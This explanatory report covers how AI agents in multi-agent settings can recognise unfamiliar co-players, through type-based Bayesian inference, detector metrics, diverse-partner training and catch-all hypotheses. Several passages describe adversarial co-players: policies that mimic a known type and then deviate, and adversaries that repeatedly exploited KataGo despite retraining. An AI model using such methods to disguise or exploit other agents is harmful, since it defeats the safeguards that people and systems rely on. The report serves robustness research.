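# Recognising when an AI agent faces a co-player unlike any it was trained with

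## What makes a co-player unfamiliar to an agent?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as driving a passenger across town or agreeing a price. Many agents work among other agents, called co-players, whose actions partly determine their results. Developers prepare an agent for this by training it alongside certain partners and opponents, or by giving it models of them. After deployment, it meets others. This report covers how an agent can recognise that a co-player resembles none of those it has a model of, and whether recognising this can make it act more carefully.

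Driverless taxis already meet unfamiliar co-players. A video that circulated in October 2026 shows a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars along both sides. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news item based on the video, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room, but the cars remained stuck. Each ran its own company's software and could not negotiate with the others. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, attributes such standoffs to the cars having learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now meeting other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This is a blogger's interpretation of a street scene, and the video cannot show what any of the three programs computed. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) had already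 described nearly the same situation in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, where a company trains all its cars with one learning algorithm and then sends them onto roads where they must cooperate with another company's cars.

### Policies, types and the known set

In this example, the Waymo is "our agent". A co-player is any other agent, human or machine, partner or opponent, whose actions affect the outcome for our agent. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" in the same broad sense, which can mislead newcomers to the literature.

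A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, write this as P(a | H), where H is the sequence of observations so far and a is an action the co-player might take next. On the narrow street, H might hold the positions and speeds from the last ten seconds, and the Cybercab's policy might then give a probability of 0.7 to waiting, 0.2 to reversing and 0.1 to creeping forward. Our agent sees only what the Cybercab does, not these probabilities. In some settings an agent can't see the actions directly either. A soccer robot, for example, has to infer a teammate's pass from the movement of the ball.

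A type is a hypothesised policy that a co-player might be following. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2019) describes the usual treatment of a type as a black box that maps a history to action probabilities, so a type can be a hand-written rule or a neural network. An expert may supply the types, or the agent may have learned them in earlier encounters. The known set consists of the types or training partners that the agent has a model of. During an encounter, the agent typically uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the types that best predicted the co-player's actions.

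An unfamiliar co-player is one whose policy is not well described by anything in the known set, whatever its intentions. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Albrecht and Stone's survey reports experiments in a pursuit game where an agent did well with teammates whose exact types it lacked, as long as it had similar ones. Albrecht and Stone also have a method that estimates adjustable numbers inside a type. With a similar method, a single type for "driver who keeps a fixed gap" could cover drivers who keep many different gaps. The known set can therefore cover far more co-players than the agent met in training.

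*An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) measures how well an agent knows its teammates. It compares the action probabilities the agent expects with the true ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for a prediction no better than treating all actions as equally likely, and as low as −1 for worse predictions. The overall score is the average over situations.

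Their example is a game in which two agents each pick one of two actions and earn a reward only if the picks match. Our agent considers two types of teammate equally likely: one always picks the first action, and the other copies our agent's last pick. Suppose the teammate is the copier. If our agent last picked the first action, both types would pick the first action, so the prediction is correct and scores 1. If our agent last picked the second, the two types would pick different actions, so the prediction is an even split and scores 0. The average score is 0.5.

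Suppose the teammate is instead one that always picks the second action, a policy that matches neither type. After our agent has picked the first action, it is certain that the teammate will pick the first action too, so it scores −1 when the teammate picks the second. In the other situation the even split earns 0 again, so the average falls to −0.5. With the copier, our agent was unsure but one of its two models was right, whereas with this teammate it is certain and wrong half the time. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of recognition systems, makes the same point about classifiers, which need not be uncertain about an unknown input.

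Barrett and Stone's score cannot itself serve as a detector, because computing it requires the co-player's true policy. An experimenter has that policy, but our agent has only a record of actions.

### How co-players differ from other kinds of novelty

A co-player reacts to what the agent does, unlike a mattress on the road, which may be new to a driving agent but stays where it is. Barrett and Stone also measure this reactivity, by how far a teammate's action probabilities shift when the agent changes its own action. The copier scores 1, the maximum. A teammate that copies with probability 9/10 and otherwise picks the first action still scores 0.758.

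Our agent's actions therefore determine which part of a co-player's policy it sees. As long as it keeps picking the first action, the copier and the teammate that always picks the first action leave identical records, however long it watches. Similarly, a car that would yield and one that wouldn't look the same until someone has to give way. Our agent could probe by trying the second action or edging forward, but Albrecht and Stone warn in their survey that exploratory actions may change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways.

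Co-players can also change during the encounter. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish co-players that do not adapt, those whose policy changes only slightly from one step to the next, and those that may switch abruptly to an entirely different strategy. Whether a co-player has changed depends on how its policy is described. "Wait politely, then push forward after two refusals" is a single policy if the history it depends on is long enough to include the refusals. An agent that already knows this type sees nothing new when the pushing starts, but if the agent's known types depend only on the latest observation, a familiar co-player appears to become an unfamiliar one.

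Unlike a raccoon shown to a dog classifier, a co-player may have been designed by someone who studied the agent. The designer can disguise it by choosing a policy that matches a known type for fifty rounds and departs from it on the fifty-first. Both policies give the first fifty rounds the same probability, so no statistical test on those rounds can tell them apart. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also mention the opposite tactic, in which attackers in wildlife and fishery protection vary their behaviour to make it hard for guards to predict.

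### Four cases, and two properties

People use "unfamiliar" loosely for several different situations, and the right response differs from one to the next.

An ordinary stranger has different conventions but no ill intent. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) show in *The Collaboration Gap* how small the difference can be. Two language-model agents had to agree on a route through a maze, each using a map with about half the cells hidden. One gave positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same either way, so the mismatch was not apparent at first. The two agents were copies of the same model, so a breakdown in coordination does not prove that the co-player is a stranger. Agents trained by the same method can also be unfamiliar to each other. Wang and colleagues found that teams trained with the same learning algorithm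 had incompatible conventions.

A known partner may be faulty or compromised, for example because its sensors have failed or an intruder has replaced its software. Our agent recognises the vehicle, but its policy is no longer the one in the known set. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that in November 2026 a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and a second Waymo. The car in the wrong lane belonged to the second Waymo's own fleet but was not driving as that fleet should.

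A known partner that switches strategy can still be familiar, since both strategies can be in the known set. Robot soccer teams, for example, change between prepared behaviours as the match develops. After a switch, the agent's belief about which strategy its partner is using is out of date, and the agent can correct it by giving old observations less weight.

An adversarial co-player is one whose policy was chosen to make our agent do badly. A compromised partner can also be adversarial, as when an intruder takes over a fleet car to stall the others. Our agent may or may not have a model of an adversarial co-player's policy, since the label describes only the policy's purpose.

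So two properties need separating. Unfamiliarity is a relation between a policy and the known set. A co-player is harmful if its behaviour makes the outcome worse for our agent or the people it serves, by design or by accident. All four combinations occur:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A car from the same fleet, driving as it did in training | A driver who cuts into every gap, a habit the agent has a model of |
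| Unfamiliar | Another company's car that gives way sooner than any known type | A car built to exploit a weakness nobody had noticed, or a well-meaning stranger whose conventions produce a deadlock |

A detector of unfamiliarity separates familiar co-players from unfamiliar ones, whatever their goals. It flags a courteous driver whose behaviour is new to the agent, but not a queue-jumper of a kind the agent often met in training. Distinguishing co-players who share the agent's goals from those whose goals conflict with them takes information about goals and payoffs. Albrecht and Stone's survey notes that many methods for predicting actions work the same way whatever the goals are, while methods that infer intentions can interpret the same action quite differently depending on whether goals are shared or in conflict. For example, a car that stops in a gap may be making room or blocking the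 way.

### Where the question came from

Modelling other players began in game theory, with work from 1951 on players who predict each other's moves from how often each move was played before. Early chess programs had no such models and assumed a perfect opponent. By the 1990s, researchers were modelling real opponents' weaknesses to beat them by more than cautious play allowed. But an agent that tailors its play to a wrong model can itself be exploited.

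Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by reward while they act in a shared environment. The resulting teams can work very well together, but Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* that this often makes the agents perform worse with teammates they have not met. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with partners without training or agreeing on conventions with them beforehand. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They proposed testing an agent by substituting it for a randomly chosen member of a competent team and recording the team's score.

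Mirsky and colleagues list three assumptions behind ad hoc teamwork: there is no prior coordination, the agent has no control over its teammates, and everyone shares a common objective, though individuals may have further aims that do not conflict with it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) states essentially the same three. The last assumption excludes adversarial co-players by definition, so success in ad hoc teamwork provides evidence about how an agent handles well-meaning strangers but little about how it handles hostile ones.

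Stone and colleagues described the ideal teammate as having a toolbox, with a tool for each class of partner and a method for identifying the class. Such a method may still be unable to recognise that a partner belongs to none of the classes. For computer vision, *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that fit none. The problem remains open for cooperation. *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) describes an agent that draws on a library of trained policies and coordinates with new teammates when the library contains a relevant skill, but can struggle otherwise.

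### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each encounter an anomaly score, which measures how badly its history fits what the agent saw in training, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and our agent meets five familiar cars, which score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and four unfamiliar ones, which score 4, 5, 7 and 9.

The false alarm rate is the share of familiar co-players that the detector wrongly flags, here one in five, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar co-players that it flags, here three in four, or 75%. If the target is adversarial co-players, the detection rate is the share of those that it flags. Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. At 6.5, there are no false alarms, but the detection rate drops to 50%.

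AUC (area under the curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case as more abnormal than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine cars form twenty pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar car. The unfamiliar car scores higher in eighteen of them, so the AUC is 0.9.

When unfamiliar cars are rare, most of the detector's alarms may be false, even though its AUC is unchanged. If only 20 cars in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the detector with its threshold at 5 will catch 15 of them and wrongly flag 196 of the other 980, so only about one alarm in fourteen is correct.

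Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the unfamiliar behaviour and the alarm. For a stranger, the count starts at the beginning of the encounter. If a familiar partner starts behaving in an unfamiliar way at step 40 and triggers the alarm at step 52, the delay is 12 steps. Co-players that never trigger an alarm have no delay, so a short average delay means little without the detection rate. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step will wrongly flag about 63% of familiar partners at least once in 100 steps. Raising the alarm threshold lowers that figure but lengthens the delay.

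## Can training with many different partners make detection unnecessary?

A detector is useful only if the agent would act differently after an alarm. Much of the research on cooperation with strangers aims instead for a single policy that does well with almost anyone, so the agent doesn't need to know whether it has met this kind of co-player before. Such an agent raises no false alarms and loses no time waiting for evidence.

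Training with many different partners is a serious alternative to detection, because an agent with memory can open with moves that suit most partners and then adjust to what it sees, without computing an anomaly score. But the adjustments it learned in training must also suit the co-players it meets later, and the methods below differ mainly in how they try to ensure this.

### Partners from a population

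The easiest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. The copies tend to settle on conventions that outsiders don't share. Wang and colleagues measured the effect in battles from the video game StarCraft, where the maximum score is 20. They trained teams with five standard learning algorithms and then mixed members of different teams. In a battle of five against six, teams trained with MAPPO scored 18.8 among themselves, but 9.8 on average when mixed with teams from the other four algorithms. In a battle of ten against eleven, the score dropped only from 19.9 to 17.1. Wang and colleagues also left out several tasks where mixing teams made little difference, so the typical drop may be smaller.

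The usual remedy is to train the agent with a population of partners. Developers first train several partners separately and freeze their policies. They then train the agent with a partner drawn at random for each episode, so that it learns the policy with the highest average score across the population. One widely used version, fictitious co-play, also includes copies of each partner saved early and midway through its training, so that the agent practises with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones.

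Wang and colleagues added a network that condenses what the agent has seen into a list of numbers and uses the list to predict the teammates' observations and actions. The agent's policy also uses this list to choose actions. They trained this agent, called POAM, with one team from each of the five algorithms, then tested it with teams from the same algorithms that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting point and chance events of training.

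Scores fell with the new teams, both for POAM and for a version without the predicting network. POAM did significantly better than the other version in three of the five tasks and slightly better in the other two, so modelling teammates reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. A new seed is about the smallest change a developer can make, whereas another company's car would differ in its learning algorithm, its sensors and probably its reward.

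### Varying the setting as well as the partner

Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, is the standard test of cooperation with strangers. Most of the hundreds of studies that use it vary the partner but keep the kitchen the same in training and testing. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), a method from 2025, instead trains a single agent with copies of itself in many different computer-generated kitchens, so it can't memorise a route through one kitchen. The agent also worked fairly well with people.

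Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combine the two kinds of variety in a method called CECP. They first train several agents by self-play across many kitchens, saving each at an early, middle and late stage. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. During this second stage the agent also learns to predict the next state of the game. Because the next state depends on what the partner does, the agent can't predict it well without learning something about the partner. (An earlier method for two-player games, MAESTRO, also draws settings and co-players together, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes.)

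Their simplest experiment varies the partner and the goal positions independently. Two agents share a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both go to the same goal and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. CEC coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP. Training in many settings had evidently not stopped the CEC agents from forming private conventions.

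In Overcooked, CECP had the best average score on the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of the other methods had. It also came first with human partners. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with an agent from each of six methods, and the players rated the CECP agents as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

The variety of the partners can't explain all of this. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each of four populations differed in their choice of actions, and CECP's differed least (0.299 on average, against 0.429 for the most varied population). The many kitchens and the prediction task probably explain much of it. When the researchers removed the prediction task, scores with new partners dropped.

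### Preparing for the worst partner

A policy can score well on average across its training partners and still do badly with one of them. Suppose three of four partners hand over plates and the fourth never does. A policy that waits for plates might score 10 with each of the three and 2 with the fourth, for an average of 8. One that fetches its own plates might score 7 with each of the three and 6 with the fourth, for an average of 6.75. If all four partners appear equally often in training, maximising the average score favours the first policy.

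Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train for the worst mixture of partners instead. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all partners. It repeatedly measures the agent's score with each one, shifts weight towards the partners the agent does worst with, and improves the policy under the new weights. In the example, the weight would move to the partner who never hands over plates, and the agent would learn to fetch its own.

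They tested this in a cooking game with ten training partners and ten new ones, which they had produced in the same way from a different seed. The scores combine two kitchens:

| Training method | Training partners, average | Training partners, worst | New partners, average | New partners, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mixture | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Equal mixture | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
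| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

Training on the worst mixture gave the best score in every column, but its worst score fell from 225 to 66 with the new partners. It is hard to tell how much of that fall comes from unfamiliarity, because the new group may have contained a more difficult partner. Villin and colleagues also report regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best score they could find for any policy with the same partner. The largest regret was 266 in both groups, which supports the idea that the new group had a more difficult partner. But the self-play agent, which had trained with neither group, lost only 6% of its average score from the first group to the new one, while the agent trained on the worst mixture lost 27%. This suggests that unfamiliarity also mattered. With three training runs per method, neither comparison is conclusive.

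On a separate set of test partners from the Melting Pot benchmark, the worst score was 224.9, about the same as in training. How well the method generalises evidently depends on the new partners.

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners that are close to the training ones. They define the distance between two partners as the sum of the differences in their action probabilities in the situation where they differ most. If every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the agent's worst score falls by less than εT²R/2, where T is the number of steps and R is the largest possible reward per step. The bound is loose. In their test with a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, ε was 0.5 and R was 5, so the bound allowed a fall of 11.25. The worst score in training was only 3, and scores can't go below zero, so the bound ruled out nothing. The worst score actually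 stayed at 3. To know whether the guarantee covers a particular co-player, the agent would also have to know that the co-player resembles a training partner, which is the recognition problem again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this caution also lowered the agent's average score with its training partners. Each player in that game scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The worst training partner always defected, so the agent learned mostly to defect and got no practice with cooperators. It averaged 7.69 with its training partners, compared with 8.54 for the agent trained on an equal mixture, though it did slightly better than that agent with new partners. Two copies of an agent that always defects earn 3 points each over three rounds, when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating. Villin and colleagues think a policy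 with the same worst score and a better average may exist. Such a policy would have to respond differently to cooperators and defectors, so it would need some way to tell them apart.

### Searching for weaknesses without sabotage

The worst partner in a fixed population may still be easier to play with than one that nobody thought to include. Researchers can train an adversary to find partners with whom the agent does badly, but in a cooperative game the adversary can succeed by refusing to cooperate. In a cooking game, adversaries trained this way stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish, and the partner learned nothing from this.

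In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues restrict the adversary to policies that would be the best reply to some possible partner. Suppose our agent can play A or B, and its partner can play C, D or E. Both players earn a point if they play A with C or B with D, and nothing if they play A with D or B with C. If the partner plays E, both lose a point whatever our agent does. An unrestricted adversary would always play E, but a restricted one can't, because E is never a best reply. If our agent always plays A, the restricted adversary plays D, which would be the best reply to a partner who plays B. Our agent can counter by playing A and B equally often, which earns it half a point on average whether the adversary plays C or D.

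In larger games, the method trains the adversary with a separate partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, which adjusts its behaviour so that the habits the adversary picks up hurt our agent's performance. Developers discard the manipulator after training. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the adversary always ends up with a rational policy.

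The search can find partners with whom an agent scores very badly. In one small kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner that the search had found. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but this partner went counterclockwise. That habit was reasonable, and another agent could have learned it by chance.

Training against such partners helps, but how much depends on the game and the version of the method. In a kitchen where one cook passes onions to the other, a receiving cook trained with one version did almost perfectly with every partner tested. The same version did much worse in a game where two agents earn a point for picking coins of the same colour. It scored 0.98 in training but 0.25 under the stronger of two attacks, not much better than self-play's 0.16. The most robust version, which trains on regret,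 scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 under that attack.

Every agent scored zero when its partner was free to sabotage the coin game. No policy can earn anything with a partner that refuses to collect coins, so this result doesn't count against the training. An agent could still gain by recognising the situation and either leaving or asking a person for help.

### A co-player chosen after the training is over

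Almost all the partners in these experiments had some incentive to help the task succeed. An adversarial co-player is harder to prepare for, because someone can choose its policy after the agent has finished training. Researchers have found adversarial policies in simulated robotics, but the most striking results come from the board game Go.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a study first released in 2022, presented programs that beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs. One of them won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, although about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

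KataGo's developer then began using positions typical of the exploit as starting points for a small share of its training games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. New adversaries still beat them. One, using a different kind of exploit, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Another, using a variant of the old exploit, won 65% against the same version at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research. After the developer added positions from both adversaries' games to the training, a further adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

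Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, retraining KataGo each time against the latest adversary. After the original adversary, KataGo trained against eight more, and the final version beat all eight. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, then won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The defence still made KataGo harder to beat at high levels of search. Other Go programs share the weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one that uses a transformer instead of the usual kind of neural network.

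These results show that an agent can learn to beat every adversary in its training and remain easy to exploit, but they don't rule out a training mixture that works. KataGo learned mainly by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect is the cause of its vulnerability. It also met little real variety, because all the adversaries in the nine rounds exploited the same basic weakness. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo, an advantage that few strangers have. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since, so its current strength against such attacks may be different.

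### What remains for a detector to do

Broad training seems more useful than detection when the agent meets well-meaning strangers who resemble its training partners. Detecting a stranger doesn't improve the agent's play unless it has a good policy to switch to. Detection is more useful with co-players outside that group, including saboteurs and adversaries.

A broadly trained agent may already hold some of the information that a detector needs. Zhang and colleagues could read a partner's skill from the internal state of a CECP agent, and more accurately as the game went on. The agent also used this information, for example by putting an onion in a different pot when its partner was a beginner. But the readout could only classify a partner as early, middle or late in training. It sorted human players into the same three categories, with no option for a player who fitted none of them.

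The agent's prediction errors might be a better signal, since they can be large for a partner of any kind. But CECP agents predicted people's movements better in games that went well, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean that skilled players are easier to predict. A detector that relied on poor predictions could therefore flag clumsy beginners along with truly unfamiliar partners, and miss a skilled adversary whose moves were easy to predict.

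## Why can an agent be sure of a co-player's type and still be wrong?

An agent that infers its co-player's type usually has no category for a co-player that fits none of the types it knows, a limitation it shares with the readout from CECP agents. With such a co-player, it can become almost certain of a wrong type, and further evidence can make it even more certain.

### How an agent infers a type

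Type-based reasoning combines Bayes' rule with planning. Before the encounter, the agent gives each type in the known set a prior, the probability it assigns before seeing any evidence. After each action by the co-player, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The posterior, or updated probability, of a type θ after a history H is

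Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) × L(H | θ) / Σ [P(θ′) × L(H | θ′)]

where P(θ) is the prior. The likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities that θ gave to the actions the co-player took. The sum runs over the types θ′ in the known set and nothing else. The agent then works out the payoff it would expect from each of its own actions with each type, averages these payoffs using the posterior as weights, and takes the action with the highest average. This is its best response to the mixture of types.

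Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turned the idea into a general algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination (HBA). It is named after John Harsanyi's games with hidden types and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead. In HBA, the user supplies the types. An agent using PLASTIC, another well-known method, instead learns them from the teams it has worked with, then estimates which of those teams its new teammates most resemble.

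Methods from 2025 and 2026 keep this structure but change its components. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model classifies the teammate as one of a finite set of types, and the agent plays the policy trained for that type. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) assigns probabilities to four styles of play (aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic), updates them between matches and uses them to blend four policies. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) compares identifying the opponent before choosing a stored policy with learning which one to use directly from reward.

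Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) show in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* why developers use types instead of training one policy for everyone. In their simplest game, one player uses one of four actions to signal a number from 1 to 4, and the other guesses the number. Each trained pair has its own code. With few training partners, a single policy did about as well as a method that picks a specialist for the new partner, but it fell behind as the number of training partners grew.

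*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) extends a classic result from game theory to type-based reasoning. It shows that an agent's predictions eventually become correct if the co-player has one fixed type, that type is in the known set, and every type has a positive prior. The agent may still never learn which type it faces. Suppose two types both cooperate as long as our agent does, but after a defection one turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If our agent defects and the co-player turns hostile at once, the evidence will only ever favour the second type by five to one. The guarantee doesn't hold when the true type is missing from the set, and the agent can then be sure of a type and still predict badly.

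### Twenty rounds with an unfamiliar co-player

Suppose our agent has a model of two types of co-player. One cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent initially assigns them equal probability. In each round it can trust the co-player, for a reward of +5 if the co-player cooperates and −10 if it defects, or stay cautious, for a reward of +1 either way. The real co-player cooperates with probability 0.65, and the agent observes it cooperating in 13 of 20 rounds.

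Each cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% type by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. Thirteen cooperations and seven defections make six more cooperations than defections, so the odds are 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1, and the posterior on the 90% type is about 0.999998. The agent therefore expects trusting to yield 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 per round, but it actually yields 0.65 × 5 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.25, whereas caution would have yielded 1.

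The posterior is so high because the 10% type fits the record extremely badly. The 90% type also fits it badly, giving the exact sequence a probability of about 2.5 in 100 million, whereas the co-player's true policy gives it about 2.4 in a million, 94 times as much. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit because the types' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Albrecht and colleagues warn that posteriors rank the types relative to one another and are "no measure of truth".

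Longer observation doesn't help, because with this co-player the odds in favour of the 90% type typically almost double with each further round. The record does contain evidence of a problem, since the 90% type would be expected to defect twice in 20 rounds and this co-player defected seven times. To notice this, the agent has to test whether the 90% type fits the record, not just whether it fits better than the other types.

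### When wrong types do no harm

If the co-player had cooperated 80% of the time, our agent would have earned 2 per round from trusting, less than the 3.5 it expected but more than it would have earned by being cautious. Trusting is the better choice whenever the cooperation rate is above 11/15, or about 73%. If the true rate is above that, believing in the 90% type doesn't reduce the agent's earnings.

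Albrecht and colleagues derive more general conditions for tasks that an agent either completes or fails to complete. They compare the agent with an ideal one that plans in the same way but always knows the co-player's true type. In one example, the agent must choose the same action as a co-player that alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers two types: one always goes right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" for the second round, so the agent completes the task by then whatever its beliefs. If the agent instead considers only one type, which alternates starting with right, it picks the wrong side in every round and never completes the task, though it always expects to succeed.

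They call a set of types critical if it can trap the agent in situations where the agent expects its actions to complete the task but only different actions would. If the set isn't critical, the guarantee depends on which actions the agent chooses. If every action it chooses could truly lead to completion, it has some chance of completing any task that the ideal agent has some chance of completing. If it chooses only actions that the ideal agent might also have chosen, and doesn't value early completion over late, it is as likely to finish as the ideal agent. A stricter condition, that the task unfolds with the same probabilities at every step for both agents, also guarantees that they have the same chance of finishing by any given deadline.

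Developers can check that last condition with existing software if they know the co-player's true type. The agent doesn't know that type during an encounter, so it can't use these results to check whether its own types are safe. The results also concern finishing a task, not the running total of payoffs that matters in the 20-round game.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

One remedy is to add a catch-all type that stands for every co-player outside the known set. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent then needs a prior and a likelihood for that type, but "none of these" doesn't predict any particular behaviour. In *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), a reprint of a discussion published in 1962, the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

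*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes one way to get a likelihood. Haldane compared the hypothesis that a generalisation always holds with the hypothesis that it doesn't, and if it doesn't, he treated every rate of confirming cases as equally likely. For our agent, the catch-all then becomes a co-player with a fixed but unknown cooperation rate. The 20-round record has a probability of about 6 in 10 million under this catch-all, 24 times its probability under the 90% type. Updating the catch-all on the record gives a 14/22, or 64%, probability of cooperation in the next round.

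This version still leaves out every co-player that reacts to what our agent does. To include those, the agent could treat all action probabilities as equally likely after every possible history, independently for each history. Because no history ever repeats, the agent then gives each action a 50% chance in every round, however long it watches. This gives the record a probability of about 9.5 in 10 million. The table shows how each version affects our agent's decision when the two original types share the rest of the prior equally.

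| Meaning of "none of these" | Prior | Posterior after 20 rounds | Expected payoff from trusting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed cooperation rate | 10% | 84% | +0.17 | Caution |
| Any fixed cooperation rate | 1% | 33% | +2.20 | Trust |
| Any policy at all | 10% | 89% | −1.86 | Caution |
| Any policy at all | 1% | 43% | +0.91 | Caution |

With a prior of 1%, the agent's decision depends on which of two reasonable likelihoods its developers picked. The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. If the co-player kept cooperating 65% of the time, the probability of the fixed-rate version would rise from 1% to about 97% after 40 rounds. By then the agent may have trusted a harmful co-player for most of the encounter. The coin-flip version also becomes weaker in games with more actions. With ten actions, it gives each a probability of only 0.1, so the agent will come to favour a wrong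 type that typically gives the observed actions a slightly higher probability.

Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all should have a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, include one but leave its prior and likelihood unspecified because no theory supplies them. One can still compute how much more probable one known hypothesis is than another, but not how probable either is. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues against rejecting catch-alls on the usual ground that nobody has a principled way to choose their probability. An agent can't compare trusting with caution unless it assigns the catch-all a probability, or at least a range.

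### Letting the set of types grow

The agent can instead add types as it goes along. Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who assumes that 1% of dishes are contaminated in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. Bayes' rule makes the careless kitchen over three million times as probable as the careful one, although even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about three times in 10,000. It then occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme, this new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all's share, the old results count as evidence for it, and the old hypotheses keep their odds relative to one another.

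If our agent added a 65% type after the 20 rounds, with the same prior as the 90% type, the new type's posterior would be about 99%. That posterior overstates the evidence, because the agent chose 65% to fit the record. The agent could also add a type that reproduces the exact sequence of 20 actions. That type would have a likelihood of 1, about 39 million times that of the 90% type, and could predict anything for round 21. An agent that adds types after seeing the actions therefore has to give very specific ones very small priors, or judge them only on later rounds.

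An agent that adds hypotheses along the way can also lose its guarantee of eventually predicting well. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme for adding hypotheses lacks the usual guarantee that beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a modified scheme that keeps a version of it. Neither a scheme for adding hypotheses nor a catch-all supplies the new hypothesis itself.

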